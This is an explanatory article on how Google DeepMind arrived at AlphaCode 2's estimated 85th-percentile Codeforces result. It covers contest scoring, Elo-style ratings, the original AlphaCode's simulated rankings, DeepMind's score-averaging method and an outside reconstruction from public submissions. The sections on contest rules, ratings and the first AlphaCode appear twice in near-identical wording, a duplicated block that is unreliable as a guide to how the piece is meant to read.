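# AlphaCode 2's estimated 85th-percentile result on Codeforces

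## Codeforces contests and the first AlphaCode result

AlphaCode 2 is a program-writing system that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made public on 6 December 2023 alongside its Gemini language models. The *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) estimates that the system did better than 85% of entrants in contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming website. AlphaCode 2 never took part in those contests live, and the estimate compares it with contest entrants, who are a different group from the site's users as a whole.

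### How a contest works

In competitive programming contests, entrants have a fixed time to write programs that solve stated problems, and a server judges the programs automatically on hidden tests. Codeforces holds a contest roughly every week. *Codeforces Round 1049 (Div. 2)* (shorya1835, 2025) describes a fairly ordinary one, which lasted two hours and had six problems, with the first worth 500 points and the last 2,750. Entrants see all the problems at once and can solve them in any order, though the usual advice is to start with the easiest.

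A problem consists of a short story or description, a specification of the input and output, and one or more example tests, which are sample inputs with their correct outputs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), the paper on AlphaCode 2's predecessor, reprints a medium-hard problem called Backspace. It gives two strings of letters and asks whether someone typing the first, but pressing backspace in place of some of the letters, could end up with the second. The example tests use short strings, such as "ababa", which can become "ba", but the problem allows strings of up to 100,000 letters and gives a program two seconds to run. Trying every combination of keypresses would therefore work on the examples but run out of time on the hidden tests, so the entrant has to find a faster method.

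Anyone can run the example tests before submitting. The hidden tests often come in two batches. Under the official rules posted by MikeMirzayanov, the site's founder, the server first runs a submission on a small set called pretests and reports the verdict immediately. After the contest, it runs the remaining programs on the full set, and the points become final after that. During the contest, entrants can also "hack" a rival's program by supplying an input that breaks it.

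Codeforces ranks entrants in two ways, which djm03178, a user of the site, sets out in a guide. In the standard format a problem loses value as the clock runs. Solving a problem with initial value x at minute t of a contest lasting d minutes, after w wrong submissions, earns

max(0.3x, x − 120xt/(250d) − 50w)

points, with the time term rounded down. In a two-hour contest a 1,000-point problem loses four points a minute. Someone who solves it at the half-hour mark after two wrong tries gets 1,000 − 120 − 100 = 780 points, and nobody who solves it gets less than 300.

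The other format is based on the rules of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main university competition. It ranks entrants by the number of problems they solve and breaks ties by time penalty. The penalty for each solved problem is the minute of the accepted submission plus ten minutes for every wrong one before it, so the entrant above would receive 50 penalty minutes. Easier contests use this format, as do "Educational" rounds such as the one awoo (2022) announced for users rated below 2100.

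Both formats penalize wrong submissions only if the entrant eventually solves the problem, so a program that can submit ten candidates incurs no penalty if all ten fail. If the tenth solves a 500-point problem, the nine wrong submissions would take off 450 points, but the floor keeps the score at 150.

### Divisions, ratings and two kinds of percentile

Codeforces sorts its contests into divisions by difficulty and restricts which users' ratings each division can change. It also rates problems, so that a user rated 1500 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 1500 on first seeing it. In *CodeElo*, a benchmark built on the site, Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tabulated the contests held between May and November 2024.

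| Division | User ratings admitted | Average problem rating | Average number of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1900 and up | 2533 | 7.0 |
| 1+2 | all | 2106 | 9.1 |
| 2 | up to 2100 | 1779 | 6.5 |
| 3 | up to 1600 | 1436 | 7.5 |
| 4 | up to 1400 | 1276 | 8.3 |

Stronger users can still enter a Division 2 contest "out of competition", without affecting their rating. Even so, beating 85% of a Division 2 field is easier than beating 85% of a combined Division 1+2 field, and Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on both kinds of contest.

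A Codeforces rating is an Elo-like number, after the system that chess uses, computed from a user's results in rated contests. The system treats a contest as a large set of pairwise matches. If two entrants have ratings A and B, the chance that the first finishes ahead is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

which gives 50% for equal ratings, about 76% for a lead of 200 points and about 91% for a lead of 400. The same formula also runs backwards. For someone with no rating, one can add up the chances that each entrant would finish ahead of them and look for the rating at which that sum matches the place they actually took. Quan and colleagues rate language models in this way.

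Codeforces gives users titles based on their ratings. According to cforces' *Rank*, a documentation page for a software library that reads the site's data, Experts are rated 1600 to 1899 and Candidate Masters 1900 to 2099. Google DeepMind placed AlphaCode 2 "just between" these two titles, which meet at 1900. Two lower titles, Pupil (1200 to 1399) and Specialist (1400 to 1599), are relevant to the first AlphaCode.

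Ratings estimated for software after a contest can be off by hundreds of points, enough to span a whole Codeforces title. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimated ratings for five language models on Codeforces contests from 2025 and varied the procedure. Submitting a model's failed programs before its correct one, instead of after, changed a rating by as much as 394 points. One model was rated 2070 on Division 2 contests and 948 on Division 4, and another's average rating changed by 349 points when the researchers reran the same contests.

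There are also two ways to express a performance as a percentage of people beaten. The entrant percentile is the share of a contest's entrants who finished below a given score, and the user percentile is the share of rated Codeforces users whose rating is below a given rating. The two can differ widely because some users compete far more often than others. Suppose a site has 20 strong users who enter every contest and 80 weaker ones who each enter one in four. A typical contest then draws 40 people, half of them strong. A program that beats all of the weaker users and none of the strong ones has a user percentile of 80 but an entrant percentile of 50.

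### The original AlphaCode's ranking

DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) announced the original AlphaCode in February 2022, and Li and colleagues published the work in *Science* that December. They knew of no earlier program competitive with human entrants. AlphaCode's level is modest by later standards. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI placed its o3 model among the top 200 active Codeforces participants, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a Gemini model solved enough problems at the ICPC World Finals to rank second among the university teams.

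For each problem, AlphaCode generated a huge number of candidate programs, up to a million in some experiments, and ran them on the example tests, which eliminated about 99%. It then grouped the remaining programs by how they behaved on further made-up inputs and submitted one from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all. In *A short comment on AlphaCode*, Ernest Davis (2022) estimated that without the example tests, AlphaCode's success rate would fall by a factor of about 100, whereas human entrants would mostly manage with a little more work.

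To compare AlphaCode with people, Li and colleagues used all ten Codeforces contests held from 1 to 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 entrants. AlphaCode's training data dated from July 2021 or earlier, so it could not have included the problems. The team simulated participation by submitting AlphaCode's programs to the real Codeforces judge after the contests had ended, then working out where its scores would have ranked in the official standings. Using the real judge was sensible, because when the team checked a sample of programs that had passed the tests in its own dataset, 46% were wrong or too slow.

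The judge could not supply submission times, which affect rank in both scoring formats, so the team simulated them. It assumed that 7,500 of Google's AI chips produced programs throughout a two-hour contest, and that one program was submitted early on, five around the middle and the rest near the end. Submissions went in sooner if enough candidates had already passed the example tests. An easy problem might be solved in the second minute and a hard one in the 110th.

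This gave the "estimated" ranking. The team also computed a best case, with the smallest possible time penalty for every solved problem, and a worst case with the largest. These bounds stand in for having many more chips or far fewer. Averaged over the ten contests and three runs of the procedure, the results were:

| Assumption about time | Entrants who did better than AlphaCode | Entrants it beat, roughly |
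|---|---|---|
| Best | 48.4% | 52% |
| Estimated | 54.3% | 46% |
| Worst | 77.2% | 23% |

The middle row is the source of the phrase "top 54%", which DeepMind (2022) used when the *Science* paper came out. It means that AlphaCode ranked above about 46% of competitors, compared with an estimated 85% for AlphaCode 2.

The gap between the best-case and worst-case estimates is wide because AlphaCode solved so few problems. In one of the ten contests it solved only the easiest problem, in the second minute, and the estimate put 46.3% of entrants ahead of it. If it had submitted the same program at the last moment, 95.7% would have been ahead. Whether it ranked above or below about half the entrants therefore depended on little more than speed. Li and colleagues argue that the true ranking is closer to the best case, since people also tend to submit their solutions to easy problems early. I find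 no reason to doubt that for a laboratory with thousands of chips, but it means the ranking partly measures hardware.

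## Codeforces contests and the first AlphaCode result

AlphaCode 2 is a program-writing system that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced on 6 December 2023 alongside its Gemini language models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) estimates that the system did better than 85% of entrants in contests on Codeforces, a popular competitive programming website. The estimate needs careful reading because AlphaCode 2 did not compete in those contests live, and because contest entrants differ as a group from the site's users.

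### How a contest works

In competitive programming, entrants write programs to solve problems in timed contests, and a server judges the programs automatically on hidden tests. Codeforces holds a contest roughly every week. shorya1835 (2025) announced a fairly ordinary one in *Codeforces Round 1049 (Div. 2)*, with six problems to solve in two hours. The first problem was worth 500 points and the last 2,750. Entrants see all the problems at once and can attempt them in any order, though the usual advice is to begin with the easiest.

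A problem consists of a short story or description, a specification of the input and output, and one or more example tests, which are sample inputs with their correct outputs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), the paper on AlphaCode 2's predecessor, reprints a medium-hard problem called Backspace. Given two strings of letters, a program must determine whether someone typing the first, but pressing backspace in place of some of the letters, could end up with the second. The example tests use short strings, such as "ababa", which can become "ba". The hidden tests can use strings of up to 100,000 letters, and the program has two seconds to run. Trying every combination of keypresses would work on the examples but take too long on the longest strings, so the entrant has to find a faster method.

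Anyone can run the example tests before submitting. The hidden tests often come in two batches. Under the official rules posted by MikeMirzayanov, the site's founder, the server first runs a submission on a small set called pretests and reports the verdict at once. After the contest, it runs the surviving programs on the full set, and the points become final. During the contest, entrants can also "hack" a rival's program by supplying an input that breaks it.

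Codeforces ranks entrants in two ways, which djm03178, a user of the site, sets out in a guide. In the standard format, which the harder contests normally use, a problem loses value as the clock runs. Solving a problem with initial value x at minute t of a contest lasting d minutes, after w wrong submissions, earns

max(0.3x, x − 120xt/(250d) − 50w)

points, with the time term rounded down. In a two-hour contest a 1,000-point problem loses four points a minute. Someone who solves it at the half-hour mark after two wrong tries gets 1,000 − 120 − 100 = 780 points, and nobody who solves it gets less than 300.

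The other format borrows its rules from the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main university competition. It ranks entrants by the number of problems they solved and breaks ties with a time penalty. The penalty for each solved problem is the minute of the accepted submission plus ten minutes for every wrong one before it, so the entrant above would get 50 penalty minutes. Easier contests use this format, as do the "Educational" rounds, such as the one awoo (2022) announced for users rated below 2100.

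In both formats, wrong submissions carry a penalty only if the entrant eventually solves the problem. A program that can submit ten candidates therefore loses no points on problems it never solves. If it succeeds after nine wrong submissions on a 500-point problem, the penalties would total 450 points, but the scoring floor leaves it with 150.

### Divisions, ratings and two kinds of percentile

Codeforces sorts its contests into divisions by difficulty and limits which users' ratings can change in each one. It also rates problems, so that a user rated 1500 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 1500 on first seeing it. For their benchmark *CodeElo*, which uses Codeforces problems, Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tabulated the site's contests from May to November 2024.

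| Division | User ratings admitted | Average problem rating | Average number of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1900 and up | 2533 | 7.0 |
| 1+2 | all | 2106 | 9.1 |
| 2 | up to 2100 | 1779 | 6.5 |
| 3 | up to 1600 | 1436 | 7.5 |
| 4 | up to 1400 | 1276 | 8.3 |

Stronger users can still enter a Division 2 contest "out of competition", without affecting their rating. Even so, beating 85% of a Division 2 field is generally easier than beating 85% of a combined Division 1+2 field, and AlphaCode 2's test included both kinds of contest.

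A Codeforces rating is an Elo-like number, after the system that chess uses, computed from a user's results in rated contests. The system treats a contest as a large set of pairwise matches. If two entrants have ratings A and B, the chance that the first finishes ahead is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

which gives 50% for equal ratings, about 76% for a lead of 200 points and about 91% for a lead of 400. The formula also runs backwards. For someone with no rating, one can add up the chances that each entrant would finish ahead of them, and look for the rating at which that sum matches the place they actually took. Quan and colleagues rate language models in this way.

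Codeforces assigns titles by rating range. According to *Rank*, a documentation page for cforces, a software library that handles the site's data, an Expert has a rating from 1600 to 1899 and a Candidate Master has one from 1900 to 2099. Google DeepMind placed AlphaCode 2 "just between" these two titles, whose boundary is 1900.

Ratings that researchers estimate for software after a contest are less precise than their four digits suggest. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimated ratings for five language models on Codeforces contests from 2025 and varied the procedure. Submitting a model's failed programs before its correct one, instead of after, moved a rating by as much as 394 points. One model was rated 2070 on Division 2 contests and 948 on Division 4, and another's average moved by 349 points when the researchers ran the same contests again. An error of that size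 can easily cover the full range of ratings that share a Codeforces title.

There are also two ways to turn a performance into a percentage of people beaten. The entrant percentile is the share of people who entered a given contest and finished below a given score. The user percentile is the share of rated Codeforces users whose rating is below a given rating. The two can differ widely because some users compete far more often than others. Suppose a site has 20 strong users who enter every contest and 80 weaker ones who each enter one in four. A typical contest then draws 40 people, half of them strong. A program that beats all the weaker users and none of the strong ones has a user percentile of 80 and an entrant percentile of 50.

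### The original AlphaCode's ranking

DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) announced the original AlphaCode in February 2022 and published the work in *Science* that December. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier program that could compete with human entrants. AlphaCode's performance was modest by later standards. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI placed its o3 model among the top 200 active Codeforces participants, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a Gemini model solved enough problems at the ICPC World Finals to rank second among the university teams.

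AlphaCode generated many candidate programs for each problem, up to a million in some evaluations, and ran them on the problem's example tests, which eliminated about 99%. It then grouped the remaining programs by their behavior on additional generated inputs and submitted up to ten, starting with programs from the largest groups. In *A short comment on AlphaCode*, Ernest Davis (2022) estimated that without the example tests, AlphaCode's success rate would fall by a factor of about 100, whereas human entrants would mostly manage with a little more work.

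To compare AlphaCode with people, Li and colleagues used all ten Codeforces contests from 1 to 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 entrants. They trained the system only on data from mid-July 2021 or earlier to guard against data leakage, which occurs when test problems or their solutions appear in a model's training data. The team simulated participation by submitting AlphaCode's programs to the real Codeforces judge after the contests had ended, then working out where the scores would have ranked in the official tables. Using the real judge was sensible because, when the team checked a sample of programs that had passed the tests in its own dataset, 46% were wrong or too slow.

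The judge could not provide realistic submission times, which affect rank in both scoring formats. The team therefore simulated them, assuming that 7,500 of Google's AI chips generated programs throughout a two-hour contest. The simulation submitted one program early on, five around the middle and the rest near the end, or sooner if enough candidates had already passed the example tests. Solve times could range from the second minute for an easy problem to the 110th for a hard one.

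This gave the "estimated" ranking. The team also computed a best case, with the smallest possible time penalty for every solved problem, and a worst case, with the largest. These bounds represent having many more chips or far fewer. The table gives averages over the ten contests and three runs of the procedure.

| Assumption about time | Entrants who did better than AlphaCode | Remaining entrants |
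|---|---|---|
| Best | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| Estimated | 54.3% | 45.7% |
| Worst | 77.2% | 22.8% |

The phrase "top 54%", which DeepMind (2022) used when the *Science* paper came out, comes from the middle row. It counts from the top, so it corresponds to about 46% on the scale used for AlphaCode 2's 85%, which counts from the bottom.

The gap between the best-case and worst-case rankings is wide because AlphaCode solved so few problems. In one of the ten contests it solved only the easiest problem, in the second minute, and the estimate put 46.3% of entrants ahead of it. If it had submitted the same program at the last moment, 95.7% would have been ahead. Li and colleagues say their estimate is nearer the best case because people, like AlphaCode, tend to submit solutions to easy problems early. Submitting early is plausible for a laboratory with thousands of chips, but it makes the ranking depend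 partly on hardware.

Wrong submissions could hurt AlphaCode's ranking as much as lost time. The second and third runs reused the first run's programs, reshuffled and regrouped, so they captured only part of the variation due to chance. In one contest, AlphaCode solved a single problem within its ten attempts in every run. In two of the runs it did so on the first try and ranked near the middle of the field. In the other it needed five tries, and 91.2% of entrants finished ahead of it, a figure that did not change even under the best assumption about time. Over all ten contests, the average rankings for the three runs were 60.3%, 50.8% and 51.9%. Allowing more than ten submissions per problem, which the contest rules permit, improved the average ranking to 48.8%.

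The team made one adjustment in the system's favour. For problems that accept several different answers, they replaced the printed example output with the one that human solutions most often produced, which made the filtering work better. AlphaCode solved about five such problems.

Li and colleagues also derived a rating from the same placings. They took the ten contests in order, updated AlphaCode's rating after each as Codeforces would have done, and averaged the three runs. The result was 1238, in the band for Pupil, the second-lowest title. That was higher than the ratings of 72% of users who had entered at least one contest in the previous six months, although the same placings put AlphaCode slightly below the middle of the contest entrants. Li and colleagues guess that this is because people with higher ratings compete more regularly, so they take up more of the places in any one contest,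 as in the example of the 20 strong users.

User percentiles also depend on the date and on which users are counted. Quan and colleagues, using data from late 2024, put a rating of 1261 at only about the 60th percentile of human participants. These percentiles don't describe programmers in general, since few programmers enter such contests. Davis objected to a headline saying DeepMind had declared its system as good as an average human programmer, and noted that the company had made no such claim.

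Nobody outside DeepMind had checked the ranking by the summer of 2022. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues, 2022) noted that only DeepMind had supplied information about it. The study compared AlphaCode's programs with human ones for similarity and speed, but did not examine the contest results. Anyone could inspect the submissions, however, because DeepMind had sent them from three ordinary Codeforces accounts. On the day of the February announcement, a user called Una_Shem posted the account names and suggested that they would have earned a rating of about 1300 in real contests.

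## DeepMind's own test and how it produced the 85% figure

AlphaCode 2 generates, filters and groups programs in much the same way as the original AlphaCode, and also submits at most ten per problem. The biggest change was that Google DeepMind built every component on the language model Gemini Pro, the middle of the three sizes it announced that day. It also added a scoring model to help choose the final ten.

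### From a million programs to ten

The team first fine-tuned Gemini Pro, training it further on a narrower set of data. The first round used about 15,000 competition problems and 30 million human-written programs, an updated version of the dataset that Li and colleagues had built for the original AlphaCode. The team varied the training settings to produce a family of models, because together they would write a more varied set of programs, which is more likely to contain a solution to a hard problem. A shorter second round used a different dataset, which Google DeepMind calls higher-quality but does not describe.

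Both rounds used a training objective called GOLD. Ordinary training pushes a model to give some probability to every human solution in the data, but a contest entrant needs only one program that works. GOLD therefore weights each piece of code, s, by the probability P(s) that the model already gives it:

ordinary update: Σ ∇ log P(s)

GOLD update: Σ P(s) ∇ log P(s)

Code that the model would almost never write counts for little, so training concentrates on approaches already within the model's reach.

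For each problem, the models in the family write equal shares of up to a million programs, all in C++. To keep the programs varied, the system changes the amount of randomness in the models' output from one program to the next and puts random topic and difficulty labels in the prompt. Google DeepMind reported no result on Backspace, the problem about typing one string and ending up with another, but the system might label it a "greedy" problem rated 1200 for one program and a "dynamic programming" problem rated 2400 for another. Codeforces publishes the real labels only after a contest, so an entrant could not have used them, but Li and colleagues had found that random ones improved the solve rate.

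The system then runs every program on the example tests and discards those that give the wrong output, along with the few that do not compile. This removes about 95% on average and leaves about 50,000. A program for Backspace that tries every combination of keypresses would pass this step because the example strings are short.

Next, a separately trained model writes new test inputs, and the system runs the remaining programs on them. It groups programs that produce the same outputs and keeps only the ten largest groups. Li and colleagues tentatively reasoned that correct programs tend to agree, whereas programs can be wrong in many different ways.

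Finally, a second fine-tuned Gemini Pro model gives each remaining program a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct, and the system picks the highest-scoring program from each group. Programs in a group behaved alike on the new inputs, so the scoring model can help only by detecting differences that those inputs did not reveal. For example, the slow program for Backspace could easily share a group with fast ones if the new strings were also short. The team submitted the ten chosen programs one at a time, apparently starting with the one from the largest group, until the judge accepted one or none were left.

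The scoring model cannot select a correct program from outside the ten largest groups, and group size may be a poor guide on hard problems. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) applied a similar design to the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. Choosing groups by size scored 299.87 points out of 600, about the same as submitting programs at random (300.10). Having a language model compare programs from different groups in pairs scored 446.75. Unlike AlphaCode 2, their system did not first filter programs on example tests, so the result may not apply to AlphaCode 2.

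### Twelve contests and 77 problems

Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on all 77 problems from 12 past contests, each with more than 8,000 entrants, in Division 2 or the harder Division 1+2. The team generated a million programs for each problem and sent the selected ones to the Codeforces judge.

AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the problems (about 33) within ten attempts, compared with 25% (about 19) for the original AlphaCode. AlphaCode 2 averaged just under three solved problems per contest, out of six or seven.

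A program could solve fewer than half the problems and still rank ahead of 85% of the field because many entrants in these contests solve only one or two, and their speed separates them further. In a simulation of one 2021 contest, the original AlphaCode solved only the two easiest problems, both in the 14th minute, and Li and colleagues still placed it ahead of 79% of entrants.

Google DeepMind gave no error range for the solve rate or the percentile. If the 77 problems were a random sample of contest problems, the usual 95% confidence interval around 43% would run from about 32% to 54%. That interval does not account for chance in generating and selecting the programs. The original AlphaCode's average ranking varied by almost ten points between runs because of selection alone. The company does not mention repeated runs of AlphaCode 2.

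### How a score became a percentile

The obvious way to get an average percentile is to work out the system's rank in each contest and average the ranks, as Li and colleagues did in 2022. Google DeepMind did something else this time, and explained it only in the caption to a chart. The calculation has four steps:

1. In each contest, divide every human score by the best human score, so that the winner gets 1.
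2. Plot these fractions against rank, measured as the percentage of entrants below.
3. Average the curves over the 12 contests.
4. Divide AlphaCode 2's score in each contest by the best human score, average the 12 results, and find where that average falls on the curve.

In symbols, let Hᵢ(p) be the fraction of the winner's score that someone at percentile p earned in contest i, and let aᵢ be AlphaCode 2's fraction in the same contest. The reported percentile is the value of p for which

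(1/12) Σ Hᵢ(p) = (1/12) Σ aᵢ

The chart marks this point at 87%, so the calculated figure is slightly higher than the headline 85%. The caption describes the point as "comfortably above the 85th percentile".

This method averages scores and then converts the average to a rank, which can give a different result from averaging ranks. Suppose there were only two contests, with the following invented scores, each a fraction of the winner's score.

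| Percentage of entrants below | Contest X | Contest Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.275 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

A program that scores 0.60 in contest X and 0.20 in contest Y beats 95% of entrants in X and 40% in Y, for an average percentile of 67.5%. But its high score in X offsets its low score in Y, giving an average score of 0.40, which corresponds to 80% on the averaged curve.

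The difference can also go the other way. A program that scores 0.20 in X and 0.80 in Y has percentiles of 80% and 95%, which average 87.5%. Its average score of 0.50 lies a third of the way between the last two rows, which gives a percentile of about 85%.

For AlphaCode 2, the method more likely raised the figure than lowered it. If every contest had the same curve, and the curve got steeper toward the top, any program with uneven results would do at least as well under this method as under an average of percentiles. The real curve must be steep near the top, because a program that solves 43% of the problems is unlikely to earn close to 87% of the winner's points. AlphaCode 2's results were also uneven, since it beat more than 99.5% of entrants in its two best contests. But the real contests had different curves, and the published report doesn't include the separate contest results needed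 to calculate the size of the effect.

Google DeepMind did not publish a table of those results or list the 12 contests. The paper on the original AlphaCode had given the system's rank in every contest and the number of failed attempts on every problem it solved.

The same chart shows the original AlphaCode at 46%. This matches the 2022 result to the nearest whole number. It is unclear whether the team recalculated the figure for the new contests or reused the old one, which came from the other method and a different set of contests. The company rounded the figure up elsewhere. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the language models, gives 50%, and Pichai and Hassabis wrote "nearly 50%" in the launch announcement, *Introducing Gemini*.

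### Time and wrong submissions

AlphaCode 2's scores depend on when it would have solved each problem, so the team had to simulate those times. The team assumed that the system attempts the problems from easiest to hardest and finishes generating programs for the last one at the two-hour mark. The caption gives no times for the other problems. If a contest has six problems and each gets an equal share of the time, the system would finish the first after 20 minutes, the second after 40 and the third after 60. Under the standard scoring formula for a two-hour contest, those three solutions would lose 8%, 16% and 24% of their points.

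On that reading, the schedule is stricter about easy problems than the original AlphaCode's, which allowed solutions in the second minute. It would still require a great deal of hardware. To write a million programs for each of six or seven problems in two hours, the system would have to produce about 900 a second, and it would also have to run them all on the example tests. Unlike Li and colleagues, Google DeepMind did not name the hardware it assumed or give best and worst cases for time.

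The caption mentions a time penalty but not a penalty for wrong submissions, so it is unclear whether the 87% accounts for the latter. Suppose AlphaCode 2 solved a 1,000-point problem in the 40th minute on its tenth attempt. It would score 840 after the time penalty alone, but 390 if it also lost the standard 50 points for each of its nine wrong submissions.

Codeforces waives the penalty for programs that fail the first test, as djm03178 notes in the scoring guide. This would rarely help AlphaCode 2, because the first test is normally an example from the problem statement, and the system has already discarded programs that fail the examples. The penalty's effect therefore depends on how many attempts AlphaCode 2 typically needed, which DeepMind did not publish. The original AlphaCode averaged 2.4 submissions per solved problem, or 1.4 failures, which would mean a penalty of 70 points per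 solved problem. That would be noticeable on a 500-point problem but minor on a 2,000-point one.

Under the university-style rules, contestants don't receive a single score that can be divided by the winner's. If any of the 12 contests used those rules, the team must have either combined the problem count and the time penalty somehow or ignored the penalty.

OpenAI later accounted for time and failed attempts together in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. Its researchers also simulated 12 contests and allowed ten submissions per problem. For each problem that the o3 model solved, they gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts. They listed the outcome for every problem, including one that o3 solved only after eight wrong submissions, so readers can redo the ranking under other assumptions. Readers can't do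 this with Google DeepMind's report.

### The best contests and human help

AlphaCode 2 placed above 99.5% of entrants in its best two contests out of 12, so that result indicates its peak performance. Google DeepMind did not identify these contests or say which problems raised its ranking so high. In a Division 2 contest, later problems are worth several times as much as the first, so solving one that almost nobody else solves can move an entrant ahead of thousands of others.

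The company also reported a result above the 90th percentile when people helped the system. TechCrunch quoted Eli Collins, a vice-president of product at DeepMind, who described this help as programmers "defining certain properties for the code to follow". The properties act as an extra filter. For Backspace, a programmer might specify that the answer must be "no" whenever the second string is longer than the first, because pressing backspace can never make a string longer. The system could then discard every program that breaks this rule on a generated input.

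Google DeepMind did not say how many people took part, how skilled they were or how long they spent on each problem. A strong programmer might have beaten 90% of entrants alone, and someone who can state a useful property has already done part of the reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much a typical programmer would gain from using the system. It does suggest that many of AlphaCode 2's failures came from choosing the wrong programs, since an additional filter can help only if a correct program is already among the million.

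### More samples, and what they cost

The team also found that the solve rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs generated per problem, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 programs per problem to match the solve rate of the original AlphaCode with a million, and Google DeepMind describes it as more than 10,000 times as sample-efficient.

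By these figures, going from 100 programs per problem to a million raised the solve rate from about 25% to 43%, or roughly 4.5 percentage points per tenfold increase. If the trend continued, ten million programs would bring it to about 47% or 48%. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in the original AlphaCode and warned that computing costs quickly become prohibitive. They also found that better models gained more from each increase, which made improving the model the more promising route.

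The comparison at 100 programs suggests that most of the improvement at that sample size came from the fine-tuned Gemini models writing better programs. If about 5% pass the example tests, only around five remain, and the system can submit all of them, so grouping and scoring make almost no difference. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) attributes AlphaCode 2's advance to stronger models, additional fine-tuning and learned reranking, but Google DeepMind did not test these separately. For the original AlphaCode, Li and colleagues added components one at a time and found that grouping raised a smaller model's solve rate from 24.2% to 28.4% with a million programs per problem.

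Sample efficiency also doesn't account for the computing power needed to write each program, which may be much higher for Gemini Pro than for the original AlphaCode's models. The report gives neither the size of Gemini Pro nor the computing power used. Google DeepMind acknowledged that AlphaCode 2 "requires a lot of trial and error" and was too expensive to run at scale. In the test, the system wrote 77 million programs to solve about 33 problems, or more than two million for each success. The company suggested that Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini model, would do better, but reported no test of it.

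Its other caveat was that the system relies heavily on being able to filter out obviously bad programs. Example tests can contribute a lot even with a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o1-ioi. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* estimates o1-ioi's Codeforces rating at 1807 without any filtering, 2092 after rejecting programs that failed the example tests, and 2214 with the rest of a selection procedure similar to AlphaCode's. The later o3 reached 2724 without hand-designed filtering or grouping. It ran its own programs on the example tests as it worked, and on some problems it also wrote a slow but reliable solution to check the answers of a faster one.

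## An outside reconstruction and the dispute over leaked problems

Google DeepMind did not name the 12 contests it used to test AlphaCode 2, but the system's submissions were publicly visible on Codeforces. On 7 December 2023, the day after the announcement, Horace He, an engineer who posts on the site as Chilli, used them to reconstruct the results for 11 of the 12 contests. His findings fit the 85% figure fairly well but put AlphaCode 2 well below the boundary between Expert and Candidate Master.

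### Rebuilding a run from public submissions

The accounts were easy to spot because most of their names combined an adjective with an animal, as in "huskyjackrabbit". Other users soon listed dozens of them. One was AdamantChicken2, which shortens to AC2, and the team confirmed that the joke was deliberate.

The accounts had repeatedly submitted programs to the same 12 contests, mostly between mid-October and November. Chilli picked a burst of submissions that began at about 10 p.m. on 25 October and treated it as one complete test run. For each problem, he noted whether any of the accounts had solved it and how many wrong submissions came before the first accepted one. In CodeTON Round 4, for example, the system solved four of the eight problems (A, B, C and G), with six wrong submissions on B before one was accepted. He then added simulated submission times, calculated the total score and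 used the contest's standings to find the corresponding rating. In one contest, three solved problems and 118 penalty minutes gave a rating of only 1104.

The average over the 11 contests was 1630, which he also describes as "about 1650", and the system solved 43% of the problems. The solve rate matches the published one, which is good evidence that he had found the right accounts. He also checked whether he had chosen an unusually weak run. The other runs solved only two problems that this run missed, and the runs that solved those two failed on others. The run he chose could still be one of the stronger ones.

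Nobody outside the company knows whether the team used earlier runs to choose between versions of the system. If it did, the published result would be slightly too high.

Chilli's reconstruction assumes earlier submissions than Google DeepMind's calculation, which makes his ratings a little generous. In a comment under the post, he explained that he had the system submit problem A at the start, B after 15 minutes and C after 30. Google DeepMind assumed that the system would finish the last problem at the two-hour mark, so with eight problems given equal time, each solution would arrive 15 minutes later than in his version. He also deducted points for wrong submissions, which lowers his ratings and which Google DeepMind may not have done.

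### Matching the rating to the percentile

A rating of 1630 is near the bottom of the Expert band, whereas Google DeepMind's phrase "just between" Expert and Candidate Master suggests a rating of about 1900. By the Elo formula, someone rated 1630 would finish ahead of someone rated 1900 in only about 17% of contests.

On X, Horace He put a rating of about 1650 at the 85th to 90th percentile of Codeforces users. Other sources agree. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives a rating and a percentile for several models, apparently by comparing them with the site's leaderboard of active participants. The Codeforces user 123gjweq2 calculated the 2024 rating distribution of 89,352 people who had competed in the previous six months and entered at least six contests. A comment on a post by another user, Amao_Fox, cites a 2024 distribution with the same median and puts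 Experts and above in the top 15%.

| Rating | Share of active users below it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1258 | 62% | *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* |
| 1600 | about 85% | comment on Amao_Fox's post |
| 1673 | 89% | *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* |
| 1807 | 93% | *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* |
| 1900 | 94% | 123gjweq2 |
| 2092 | 96% | *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* |

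Linear interpolation between OpenAI's percentiles for ratings of 1258 and 1673 gives about 86% for a rating of 1630 and 87% or 88% for 1650. These are percentiles of users, whereas Google DeepMind's 85% is a share of contest entrants, so their similarity does not directly confirm either figure.

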